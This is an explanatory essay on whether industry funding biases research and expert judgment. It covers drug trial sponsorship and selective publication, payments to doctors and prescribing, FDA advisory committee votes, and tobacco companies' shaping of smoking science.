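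Design covers everything else about how researchers run a trial, including the dose, the patients and what they measure. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, funded a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort after a review without industry sponsorship had found that it helped people with mild to moderately severe depression. The trial found that the herb did not work for major depression. Its authors complained, perhaps fairly, that earlier trials had used inadequate doses of the standard antidepressants. Critics replied, perhaps also fairly, that Pfizer had enrolled seriously depressed patients, whom even keen advocates of the herb did not expect it to help.

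The choice of what to measure can also affect a trial's results. Some trials measure a surrogate outcome, such as blood pressure, instead of what patients care about, such as strokes. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* covers trials from 2013 to 2015 and uses odds ratios, where a value above 1 favours the treatment. For-profit trials had an odds ratio of 3.72 on surrogate outcomes and 1.50 on clinical ones, while trials with non-profit or mixed funding had about 1.6 and 1.3. But the trials tested different treatments, so companies may simply have been testing products that have strong effects on surrogates.

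Oostrom tested directly whether trial design explains the sponsorship effect. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs had similar lengths, doses, numbers of patients and severity of illness. She estimated how much better each drug should have done given the features of its trials, and these predictions accounted for 4% of the effect. The confidence interval is very wide, from −38% to 45%, and she had no data on subtler choices, such as how closely staff monitored patients or whether the trial selected people likely to keep taking their pills. The obvious features of design are therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, but they could still explain a good part of it.

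Selective publication was a much better explanation in her tests. She had results from 77 trials that the companies or researchers had never published but others had obtained, for example from regulators. When a sponsored drug's result was one standard deviation better, the trial was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For unsponsored drugs, the difference was 3 points, which could be due to chance.

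To estimate how many trials were missing, she found 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had publicly registered between 2006 and 2010 and that met her criteria. Only 23% had results in her data, so roughly four trials had taken place for each one she could see. She then filled the gap with randomly drawn copies of the 77 unpublished trials in her data and measured the sponsorship effect again. Adding each unpublished trial once reduced the effect by 20%. Assuming that each unpublished trial represented four reduced it by about 50%. Assuming that every trial in her data, published or not, represented four reduced it by about 90%.

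The 90% figure depends on using each unpublished trial 19 times and on the unseen trials resembling the ones that came to light. Oostrom calls it a back-of-the-envelope estimate. But even in her cautious version, selective publication is the largest known cause. It also explains why the standard quality checks find so little, since they examine one trial at a time and can't detect missing ones.

Failed trials can go unpublished without anyone being dishonest. A manager may sincerely believe that a trial failed because the clinics recruited the wrong patients, and that the result is not worth writing up.

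The wording of conclusions adds further bias for anyone who reads only the end of the paper. Lima and colleagues call this "spin". Authors may, for example, describe a drug as "equally good" because a trial failed to find a difference, or emphasize a favorable secondary outcome over an unfavorable main one. Cochrane's ratio of 0.83 for agreement between results and conclusions is consistent with this. If 90% of other studies drew conclusions that matched their results, about 75% of company-sponsored ones would. Oostrom used response rates and symptom scores, so wording can't explain her findings, and any bias from wording would add to the effect she found.

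### Registering trials in advance

If the main problem is missing trials, one remedy is to pre-register every trial. Researchers enter the trial in a public registry before they enrol patients, often with the outcomes they intend to measure, so there is a record of it before anyone knows the results. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring this of any trial published in its members' journals.

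Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. She also found an effect of 0.19 in unregistered trials and about zero in registered ones, but that difference was marginally significant, and only 12% of the trials in her sample were registered.

These numbers are encouraging, but registration may not be the only cause. Norms about openness were changing at the same time, and a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results. (Oostrom cites an estimate that fewer than half complied, and nobody had paid a fine.) It is also unclear how registration would have reduced the bias, since three-quarters of the registered trials she looked for had no results in her sample, which left companies plenty of room to publish selectively. Perhaps registration works partly by stopping researchers from switching to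 a more flattering outcome, or perhaps companies are more careful when outsiders can count the missing trials. The estimate of zero may also just be imprecise, because there were so few registered trials.

Unlike disclosure of a conflict, a registry entry also shows readers that a particular trial took place and that its results are missing, so they can ask about them.

Newer rules also cover the other mechanisms. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 34-item checklist for trial protocols, the documents in which researchers plan a trial. Researchers should name the registry, explain their choice of comparator, and describe the funder's authority over the design, analysis and reporting. The checklist covers only what they write down, so a company that explains its choice of a weak comparator still satisfies it.

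### Whether to mark a trial down for its funding

Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt think some reviewers are wrong to treat any industry-funded trial as being at high risk of bias. They point out that companies have more money than university researchers and often hire specialist firms to supervise each clinic. Companies that want approval for a drug also know that regulators will examine the trial closely. These are reasons to expect industry-funded trials to be at least as rigorous as others, and on the standard checks they are. Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt cite Cochrane's finding on blinding as part of their evidence.

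The numbers partly support them. Nejstgaard and colleagues' ratio of 1.06 for funding alone gives no reason to distrust a trial merely because a company paid for it, although the preliminary COMFIT figure of 0.90 may yet overturn this. The ratio of 0.88 for trials open to the funder's influence suggests that reviewers should ask what the company did as well as whether it paid. If selective publication is the main cause, the fault lies in the collection of published trials, and reviewers can lower their confidence in the whole collection rather than mark down a single well-run trial.

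Lima and colleagues call vested interests the greatest threat to the trustworthiness of industry-funded research, and say it misleads through spin, weak comparators and selective publication. They advise readers to read the methods and results, ignore the discussion section, watch for poor comparators, and consider whether negative results are missing.

That advice works for spin and unfair comparators, which a skilled reader can spot in the paper, but it helps less with missing trials. A doctor who reads one of Wyeth's 14 trials will find sound methods, a fair comparison and a real result, but will still think too highly of Effexor if less flattering trials went unpublished. The funder's name is useful evidence here because Oostrom found a strong link between good results and publication only for sponsored drugs. A reader can therefore reasonably expect a sponsored drug to do somewhat worse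 than its published trials suggest, though funding alone is a poor reason to call a trial badly run.

### What the trials disclosed

Trial reports usually name their funder but often leave out what the funder did. *Funder and authors' financial conflicts of interest information in trial publications*, by Broager, Faltinsen and colleagues, examined a random sample of 200 reports of drug and device trials indexed in May 2022. They judged the information on authors' financial conflicts adequate in 90% of the reports, but the information on funders adequate in only 34%. More than half of the reports (58%) did not describe the funder's role in designing, running, analysing or reporting the trial. If Nejstgaard and colleagues are right that the funder's influence matters more than its money, these reports omit the information readers most need.

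Missing funder information is often easy to find. Broager and colleagues searched registries, websites and other sources for 133 trials whose reports gave incomplete funder information. They spent a median of 13 minutes per trial and found the missing information for 64 of them. Funding is reported less completely for older trials. In the COMFIT database, which draws on earlier studies, 35% of trials had no reported funding source.

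Researchers who measure the sponsorship effect mostly classify trials by the ties declared in the trial reports. The effect therefore appears even when any reader can look up who funded a trial, so disclosure has not eliminated it. Undeclared funding probably makes the measured effect too small, because some company-funded trials are counted as independent. But none of these studies compared similar trials with and without disclosure, so they can't show whether the bias would have been worse if the companies had stayed anonymous. They also didn't measure what readers believed, and there is some evidence that doctors give less weight to company-funded trials.

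Disclosure is even patchier in research on meat. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, reviewed 500 studies of meat and health published between 2014 and 2023. They classified each study's conclusion before learning of its industry ties. Of the 78 studies with declared ties, 69% had conclusions favourable to meat and 4% had unfavourable ones. Of the 323 with no ties, 9% were favourable and 64% unfavourable.

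The paper describes studies with industry ties as 16 times more likely to favour meat, but 16.4 is an odds ratio, adjusted for study design and quality. The percentages themselves, 69% and 9%, differ by a factor of about eight. That gap is far bigger than the one Cochrane found for drugs, and the quality scores did not explain it. But much of it may come from which questions researchers chose to study. The review mixes studies of different meats, diseases and comparisons, and looks only at conclusions, so it can't isolate the effect of the money as Oostrom's study of matched drugs can.

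Researchers acknowledged meat industry funding in 63 studies but declared a conflict of interest in only 33 of them. In three of the 63, they reported that the sponsor had taken an active part in the design or analysis. In another 99 studies, Teimouri and colleagues could not tell whether the authors had industry ties. Of those studies, 23% were favourable to meat, compared with 9% of studies with no ties, which suggests that some of them had undisclosed industry ties.

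## Payments to doctors and to members of expert committees

Drug companies pay for trials, and they also buy lunch for the doctors who read them, hire those doctors as speakers and consultants, and cover their travel to conferences. Between 2015 and 2017, 67% of American doctors received something, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Review Physician Prescribing Practices Across a Wide Range of Specialties*. The Hospitalist reports that companies paid doctors $12 billion in under ten years, but the median doctor got $48. The top 0.1% of orthopaedic specialists averaged $4.8 million.

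We can learn more about judgment from the small payments than from the large ones. A surgeon with millions at stake might knowingly bias a recommendation, but few doctors are likely to give a patient the wrong drug in return for a sandwich. If a sandwich changes what they prescribe, it probably does so without their noticing.

### How a lunch might change a prescription

Even a small, unrequested gift creates some sense of obligation, which psychologists call reciprocity. A doctor who has just eaten a lunch provided by a sales representative would feel rude refusing her the ten minutes her company wants. He then hears the case for one drug from someone whose job is to make it well, while nobody makes a similar case for the older generic because promoting it earns little. Weeks later, when a patient needs a drug of that type and several would do, the familiar name may come to mind first.

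Companies now do much of their marketing online, but *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions* (2026), a review of research on sales visits, finds that the personal relationship with the representative is still the main influence on what doctors intend to prescribe.

Doctors who think gifts influence only their colleagues can't all be right. If nearly every doctor were immune, gifts would influence few colleagues. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry* (2017), a systematic review, describes doctors who attended a company's all-expenses-paid symposium. Afterwards they prescribed two of the company's drugs about three times as often, yet they insisted the trip had made no difference.

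The same review has some null results. Doctors who accepted money to attend symposia or do research were more likely to ask their hospital to stock the company's drug, but those who went to company lunches and dinners were not.

### What the payment records show

Since August 2013, companies in the United States have had to report their payments to doctors. Researchers can match those reports to prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) did this in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, for about 280,000 doctors and the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes. Meals made up 95% of the payments linked to those drugs and were worth less than $20 on average.

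Doctors who had received a single meal promoting one of the drugs prescribed it more often than other doctors, after adjustment for specialty, workload and type of practice. The last column below shows roughly what each odds ratio would mean for a doctor who started at the average.

| Promoted drug | Class | Average share of prescriptions in its class | Odds ratio with one meal | Implied share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
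| Rosuvastatin | Statins (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol | Beta blockers (heart and blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan | ACE inhibitors and ARBs (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine | SSRIs and SNRIs (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The highest ratio, 2.18, is for a drug that doctors rarely prescribed, so it amounts to less than one extra prescription in a hundred. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the drugs even more often.

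DeJong and colleagues call this an association, not cause and effect. The dates are a good reason for caution, because the meals took place between August and December 2013 but the prescriptions cover the whole year, so the doctors had written many of them before the meals.

Other researchers nearly always find the same association. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received payments prescribed more of the paying company's drug, more branded drugs or more expensive ones. No study had only null results.

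Mitchell and colleagues think the payments probably cause some of the extra prescribing. Nine studies examined timing and found it consistent with that explanation, and 25 found that larger or more frequent payments went with more prescribing. The link with payment size and frequency is weaker evidence than it may seem, because sales representatives have good reason to buy more lunches for doctors who already like the drug. The reviewers also judged 21 of the 36 studies to be at serious risk of bias and could not rule out publication bias.

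### Selection or influence

Robert Steinbrook, an editor at JAMA Internal Medicine, suggested another explanation for the results on meals, MDedge reported. Doctors may go to events about drugs they already prefer. Companies may also aim their payments at doctors who treat many patients with the relevant disease. In either case, paid doctors would prescribe more of the drug even if the meals had not influenced them.

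*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* (2021) compared 102,590 doctors, matching those who had received payments for long-acting insulin in 2016 with similar doctors who had not. In 2017 the paid doctors had about 58 more insulin claims each than the unpaid doctors. But that gap had grown by only 2.4 claims since 2016, so nearly all of it already existed in the year of the payments.

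The figure of 2.4 probably underestimates the payments' effect, because payments early in 2016 could have raised prescribing later that year, and the same doctors may have been taking the company's money for years. Still, anyone who looked only at 2017 would have blamed the payments for a difference 24 times as large as the growth that followed them.

The best way to tell selection from influence is to track prescribing before and after each payment. Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, did this for cancer drugs that doctors administer to Medicare patients. Prescribing of the paying company's drug rose by 4% in the twelve months after a payment. The increase began sharply in the month of the payment and faded within a year.

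Selection can't easily produce that pattern, because a doctor who already liked the drug would have been prescribing it before the payment and would have carried on afterwards. Representatives may time their visits for when a doctor is about to try something new, but influence is the more natural explanation for the sudden start and the fading together. Carey and colleagues' 4% is also much smaller than most of the gaps in the meals study. The drugs were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but we would expect such a difference if simple comparisons mix a modest influence with a good deal of selection.

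Their design can't separate the effect of the gift from that of the sales talk that comes with it. Perhaps doctors prescribe more because they have learned something useful. If so, their patients ought to benefit, but Carey and colleagues found no improvement in mortality. Doctors who had received a payment began treating patients who were already at lower risk of dying, and spending on cancer drugs rose. The drugs may have helped in other ways, such as relieving symptoms, but the result gives little support to the idea that the payments were a form of medical education.

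### Hospitals that restricted sales visits

Between 2006 and 2012, some American academic medical centres tried to remove the conflict instead of disclosing it, by restricting visits from sales representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) used 16 million prescriptions in eight classes of drug to compare 2,126 doctors at 19 of these centres with 24,593 similar doctors who faced no such policy. It subtracted the change in one group's prescribing from the change in the other's, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as the arrival of a cheap generic.

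Before the restrictions, a drug that companies promoted through sales visits had an average 19.3% share of its class. The restrictions lowered that share by 1.67 percentage points compared with its share among the other doctors, or about 9% of its starting value. Drugs that companies did not promote this way gained 0.84 points, from 14.2%.

This is strong evidence against the idea that keen prescribers merely seek out salespeople, because the hospital imposed the rule on its doctors. It is weaker evidence against other explanations, since a hospital that bans free lunches may also be steering its doctors towards generics in other ways.

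The details of the policies seem to have mattered. Eleven of the centres limited gifts, restricted representatives' access to the building and set out how they would enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those eleven, but at only one of the eight centres whose policies lacked at least one of these parts. Policies can also fail because the people they cover don't know what the rules are. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's policy on conflicts.

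DeJong and Dudley, two of the researchers behind the meals study, warned in an editorial on these results that hospitals which keep representatives out may also cut doctors off from information about new drugs, unless doctors have another source (reported in Psychiatric News, 2017). Carey and colleagues' finding on mortality suggests that cancer patients, at least, would not lose much. Patients may lose more in fields where a new drug is a real advance and busy doctors are slow to hear of it.

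### The Sunshine Act as a test of disclosure

The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010, leaves companies free to pay doctors but makes them report what they paid. Nationwide reporting began in August 2013, and the government published the first data on the Open Payments website in September 2014, according to *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (2024). The site names each doctor and covers payments worth more than $10. In 2021 the reporting requirement expanded to include payments to physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who also prescribe.

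The law was meant partly to help patients make informed decisions, but it can do that only if they look at the records. *The Continuing Influence of Industry Payments to U.S. Physicians* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2024), from the campaign group Public Citizen, reports little evidence that people use the data to choose a doctor. A patient who does look can learn that her cardiologist accepted three lunches from the maker of a statin, but not whether the lunches changed what he prescribed.

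The law could still work without patients' involvement, by embarrassing companies and doctors. *From symbolism to substance* (2025) sets out the argument that companies may become more cautious once payments are visible, as those who must disclose have tended to do in other fields, because excessive payments put a company's reputation at risk and may attract regulators.

Whether it has done so is unclear. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (2026) cites earlier studies in which doctors prescribed fewer brand-name drugs after the law took effect, but those studies covered only certain types of drug and certain parts of the country. Several states had passed disclosure laws before 2013, and the 2026 review of doctors' conflicts concludes that those laws barely changed prescribing. The review also found mixed evidence on whether Open Payments changed the payments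 themselves.

The law's effect is hard to measure partly because it applies nationally, leaving no unaffected group of doctors for comparison. Payments remained common, with two-thirds of doctors accepting one in the three years from the start of the website's first full year, but nobody knows how many would have done so without the law. In the insulin study, companies and doctors knew in 2016 that their dealings would appear on a public website. Companies still paid doctors, and those doctors' prescribing still grew slightly faster than their colleagues'. Disclosure may have reduced the effect of payments, but it did not remove it.

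### Guidelines and committee votes

A doctor's prescription affects one patient, whereas members of expert committees influence what thousands of doctors prescribe. Some write clinical guidelines. Others sit on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where outside scientists discuss a drug and vote on questions about it before the agency decides. In 2001, a committee met before 21% of the FDA's approvals of new drugs, according to *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al.).

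*Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies of guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and narrative reviews (surveys of research that follow no systematic method). Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to favour the drug or device. The ratio was 1.20 both for reports from committees with at least one conflicted member and for narrative reviews.

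The ratio was 2.62 for opinion pieces. The reviewers suggest that editorials leave more room for interpretation than guidelines, which increasingly follow standard methods. That fits the evidence from forensic experts, who differed more on the scoring tool that left more to judgment.

Each of the four estimates is imprecise enough that chance could explain it. The range for opinion pieces, for example, is 0.91 to 7.55. The reviewers also combined all four categories and got 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44), which is unlikely to be due to chance, but they had not planned that analysis in advance. Fifteen of the 21 studies also risked the same confounding as the simple comparisons of drug trials, because they compared documents that covered different cancer drugs, for instance.

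Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a summary of the same review, advises doctors and patients to rely mainly on guidelines and reviews by authors without financial conflicts. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (2023) cites the same ratio for guidelines but says it remains uncertain how much conflicts influence recommendations. Cochrane's advice still seems sensible, because a reader who can choose between two equally good guidelines loses nothing by choosing the one whose authors have no financial conflicts.

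It is fairer to compare people who vote on the same question. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members* reports votes from the panel behind a Japanese guideline on gout, which had 18 members without conflicts and 8 with them. On one drug treatment, 17 of the 18 members without conflicts voted in favour, as did 7 of the 8 with conflicts. On another, 2 of the 18 and none of the 8 voted in favour. Eight people are too few to prove much, but these votes show no sign that members with conflicts were more likely to favour drug treatments.

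### Ties to one company and to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. On average, half of a committee's meetings included at least one member with a financial conflict.

Members whose only ties were to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had 1.49 times the odds of voting for approval as members with no ties. If half of the members without ties voted in favour, about 60% of those tied only to the sponsor would too. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds of members with no ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

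This makes sense if payments work partly through loyalty, because an adviser to five rival companies has less reason to please any one of them than if that company were the only client. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) also reports that members who received fees from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties at all. But Pham-Kanter compared each group with members who had no ties, and the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 is small enough to be chance. The idea that several conflicts are safer than one is plausible but not yet established.

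The largest effect was among members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and for no other company. Their odds ratio was 4.97, which would turn a 50% chance of voting in favour into 83%. Selection is also most likely in this group, because a company chooses its own advisory board and would be unlikely to fill it with people who doubt its products.

Some researchers doubt that these conflicts of interest affect the FDA's decisions. Lurie's team studied 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004 and found only a weak relationship between some types of conflict and voting. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes, though the team still recommended that members with large conflicts step aside, according to the Pink Sheet. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research that reached a similar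 conclusion.

That is reassuring up to a point. One or two votes seldom decide a committee's verdict. But recounting the votes without certain members assumes that everyone else would have voted the same way in their absence. A respected specialist who praises a drug in the discussion before the vote may sway colleagues who have no conflict of their own, and a recount can't detect that influence.

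The FDA tightened its rules on committee members' conflicts of interest in 2008. In Nejstgaard and colleagues' review, the one study that covered only later meetings found a weaker link. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the agency has paid less attention to the patient and consumer representatives on its committees, some of whom belong to advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund.

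### The dispute over rosiglitazone

In 2007 a meta-analysis found that people taking the diabetes drug rosiglitazone had 1.43 times the odds of a heart attack. Doctors argued about the finding in print for years. *Association between industry affiliation and position on cardiovascular risk with rosiglitazone* (Wang and colleagues, 2010) covers 202 articles that commented on the risk. Two reviewers who did not know about the authors' finances classified each article's position. The researchers then searched for the authors' financial ties in the articles and elsewhere, because only 53% of the articles contained a conflict of interest statement.

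Authors who thought the drug did not raise the risk were 4.29 times as likely to have ties to its manufacturers as authors who thought it did. The link between favourable views and ties to makers of diabetes drugs was stronger in opinion articles than in the full set, though again the estimate is imprecise. Nejstgaard and colleagues' review also found a stronger link in opinion pieces.

These authors were all writing about the same drug and largely the same evidence, which removes much of the confounding in the studies of guidelines. The comparison still doesn't show whether the money came before the opinion. An author's financial ties were a good guide to which side he would take, but they don't show that he was wrong. A large trial published in 2009 found no added risk of heart attack, and when the FDA asked for an independent re-evaluation, experts at Duke University confirmed the original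 findings, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*.

Companies also hire experts for what they know. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) outlines a statistical model that estimates each FDA committee member's skill separately from any bias towards the sponsor or its competitors. If more skilled members also tend to be more biased, excluding everyone with ties may make a committee both less biased and less competent.

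To rule out selection, researchers would have to follow experts from before a company hires them until some time afterwards, as Carey and colleagues did with prescribing, or randomly assign experts to a side, as Murrie and Boccaccini did with forensic psychologists. Comparing members with and without ties can't rule out selection, even with a large number of votes.

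## Tobacco companies and the science of smoking

American lawsuits forced cigarette makers to release millions of internal documents in the late 1990s. Researchers who study tobacco can therefore read the companies' own letters, while those who study drug companies mostly have to infer what the companies did from published results. Lisa Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* uses the documents to explain how the industry influenced which questions scientists asked about smoking and how settled the answers seemed.

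In 1953, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer accumulated, the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a joint response and hired a public relations firm. Its head, John Hill, convinced them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. They could pay for research and draw attention to scientists who doubted the link.

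On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. They said that nobody had proved smoking caused lung cancer, that cigarettes did not injure health, and that scientists needed to do more research. The industry continued to treat the matter as an "open question" for more than forty years, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

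The call for more research had some merit in 1954. The trial judge in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Kessler (2006), found that scientists reached a consensus only with the US Surgeon General's report of 1964. But a company can keep calling for more research after every new study. The companies had also agreed not to advertise their cigarettes as less risky than a rival's, a claim that would have implied that other brands were dangerous.

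### Choosing the questions

The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. They said it would fund independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer, but Bero reports that, according to internal documents, its real purpose was public relations. Sugar producers had created a similar research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the sugar foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, joined the tobacco committee in 1954.

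The council's board of respected scientists didn't review all of its grants. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", which lawyers helped choose and design. Law firms that represented tobacco companies also funded research directly, including work on genetic factors in lung disease and on how stress and low-protein diets affect health. In 1978 the general counsel of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson told its chairman that some special projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry.

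Suppose one of these studies correctly finds that people under severe stress get more lung disease. This doesn't make cigarettes safer, because stress and smoking can both cause disease. But if the industry pays for twenty such studies, on topics such as stress, genes and diet, someone who reads them all will come away thinking that smoking is just one of many possible causes. This can happen even if every study is sound, every scientist is honest, and every paper names its funder.

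The bias here comes entirely from which questions tobacco companies funded. Independent studies would also show that stress is bad for people. The methods that detect bias in drug trials would miss this bias, because they take each study's question as given.

The Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette makers founded in 1988, seems to have worked partly in this way. By then the industry was more worried about second-hand smoke. Between 1989 and 1993 the centre awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by outside scientists, and 70% of those projects studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It awarded another $4 million to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives. Almost two-thirds of those studied second-hand smoke, and most measured how much smoke people were exposed to, not whether it made them ill.

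Bero suggests that the scientists' projects gave the centre credibility and diverted attention from tobacco, while the executives' projects produced data for government hearings. This is an inference about motive, but the projects' topics fit it. Second-hand smoke, the subject that threatened the industry's sales, made up a much larger share of the executives' projects than of the scientists'.

### Making the answers look unsettled

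A study can also mislead by being too small. *Passive smoking* (Peto and Doll, 1986) discusses a study that compared non-smokers married to smokers with other non-smokers. The study estimated that the relative risk of lung cancer for those married to smokers was about 1.1. But it had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer, and the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 2.4. The results were consistent with second-hand smoke halving the risk or more than doubling it. The Times reported on the study and said in its headline that passive smoking posed "no significant danger", and an industry-funded British trade body quickly used the article.

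The industry also tried to change the standard of proof. In the 1990s Philip Morris lobbied European officials to adopt rules for "good epidemiological practice", under which they would have disregarded any relative risk below 2. Reviews put the relative risk of lung cancer from living with a smoker at about 1.2, so the rule would have excluded that finding however many studies confirmed it. Such a rule addresses a reasonable concern, because confounding can produce a small difference more easily than a large one. But a 20% increase in a fatal disease can kill many people if millions are exposed, and a fixed cutoff prevents officials from weighing the evidence that the increase is real.

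The US Environmental Protection Agency revised its 1992 assessment of second-hand smoke in response to some valid criticisms from the tobacco industry. Bero writes that this improved the report, though the volume of industry comments probably delayed it.

The industry seems to have had a large effect on the public debate. Evidence that second-hand smoke is harmful grew between 1981 and 1994, but 62% of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on the subject concluded that the research was controversial. Only 15 of the 121 studies cited in the articles came from industry-sponsored projects or publications, but journalists quoted industry representatives in about half of the newspaper articles. The industry therefore probably created more doubt by criticising other people's studies than by publishing its own.

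### Reviews of second-hand smoke

Few people read every study on a subject, so politicians and doctors rely on review articles. In a 1998 paper, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking from 1980 to 1995. They found the reviews in two medical databases and a collection of papers from scientific symposia. The tobacco industry had sponsored several of the symposia.

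| Authors of the review | Found passive smoking not harmful | Found it harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 29 (94%) | 2 | 31 |
| Without such ties | 10 (13%) | 65 | 75 |

Barnes and Bero then controlled for each review's quality, whether it was peer-reviewed, which diseases it covered, and its year of publication. The odds ratio for industry ties was 88.4, and no other factor was significantly associated with the conclusion.

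Of the reviews by industry-affiliated authors, 94% found passive smoking harmless, compared with 13% of other reviews. That is a sevenfold difference, far more than the factor of 1.34 that Cochrane found for favourable conclusions in company-sponsored drug studies. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* misreports an odds ratio of 88 as meaning that the industry-affiliated reviews were 88 times more likely to find passive smoking harmless, and Bero's own chapter contains a similar mistake.

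The confidence interval for the odds ratio is very wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, mainly because only two reviews by affiliated authors found harm, but even the low end is a large effect. The estimate for quality is much less precise (below 0.1 to 67.5), so higher-quality reviews may have reached different conclusions from lower-quality ones. The study shows only that differences in quality don't explain the gap between authors with and without industry ties.

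Because the tobacco industry sought out scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful, Barnes and Bero's comparison doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind. Ten reviews by authors without known industry ties also found passive smoking harmless, so some scientists held that view without being paid to. Still, a reader who knew whether a review's authors had industry ties could have predicted its conclusion very well. Readers usually couldn't have learned about those ties from the review itself, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, according to the BMJ.

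### What disclosure left out

In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The industry argued that some supposed non-smokers in such studies actually smoked, and that researchers were blaming husbands' smoke for cancers caused by the wives' own smoking. Tobacco companies paid for a study in Japan to support this argument. A law firm managed it, an industry scientist supervised it, and an industry consultant, Peter Lee, published it in 1995 as sole author.

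The paper acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry". That was true, but it left out who had run the study. One of the original Japanese investigators, who had kept the data, later reported that Lee's analysis omitted results that did not support the industry's argument, and that including them changed the conclusion. Two years before the paper appeared, Law's *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality* (1993) had criticised a book by Lee on passive smoking for not revealing that he consulted for the industry.

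Enstrom and Kabat (2003) published *Environmental tobacco smoke and tobacco related mortality in a prospective study* in the British Medical Journal with a much fuller disclosure. They followed 35,561 Californians who had never smoked and compared those married to smokers with those married to non-smokers. They found no significant increase in deaths from heart disease or lung cancer among those married to smokers, but did not rule out a small effect.

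Critics objected that the study had no truly unexposed group. When it began in 1959, many people with non-smoking spouses breathed smoke at work and elsewhere, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Enstrom and Kabat replied in the paper that this could not have hidden a relative risk of about 1.3 among women. They found a relative risk of death from lung cancer of 0.99 for women, with a range of 0.72 to 1.37 that includes the usual estimate of 1.2. Their results for heart disease conflict more clearly with earlier reviews, which put the relative risk at about 1.25, above their range for women of 0.94 to 1.08.

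Enstrom and Kabat's statement of funding and competing interests met the journal's requirements and ran to 305 words, compared with an average of 127 in the journal's other research articles that month. They disclosed that the Center for Indoor Air Research had supported the work, and that its money came mainly from tobacco companies. Enstrom added that he had taken industry money "in recent years" because he could not get equivalent funds elsewhere. Kabat said he had received none until the previous year, when he wrote a review for a law firm with tobacco clients.

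The industry's internal documents add a good deal:

- Enstrom first asked the Council for Tobacco Research for money in 1975, and it began funding him in 1992.
- In 1997 he told Philip Morris that he needed substantial support to "effectively compete against the large mountain of epidemiologic data and opinions" on smoking. The company gave him $150,000.
- The Center for Indoor Air Research approved $525,000 for the study under a programme that industry executives controlled.
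- An internal critic raised several of the objections that scientists made after publication, but thought that the involvement of two former American Cancer Society officials would add credibility.
- The disclosure said that a California research programme had "denied" further funding. It did not say that the programme's reviewers had judged the project's scientific merit inadequate, in a year when its budget fell by 85%.

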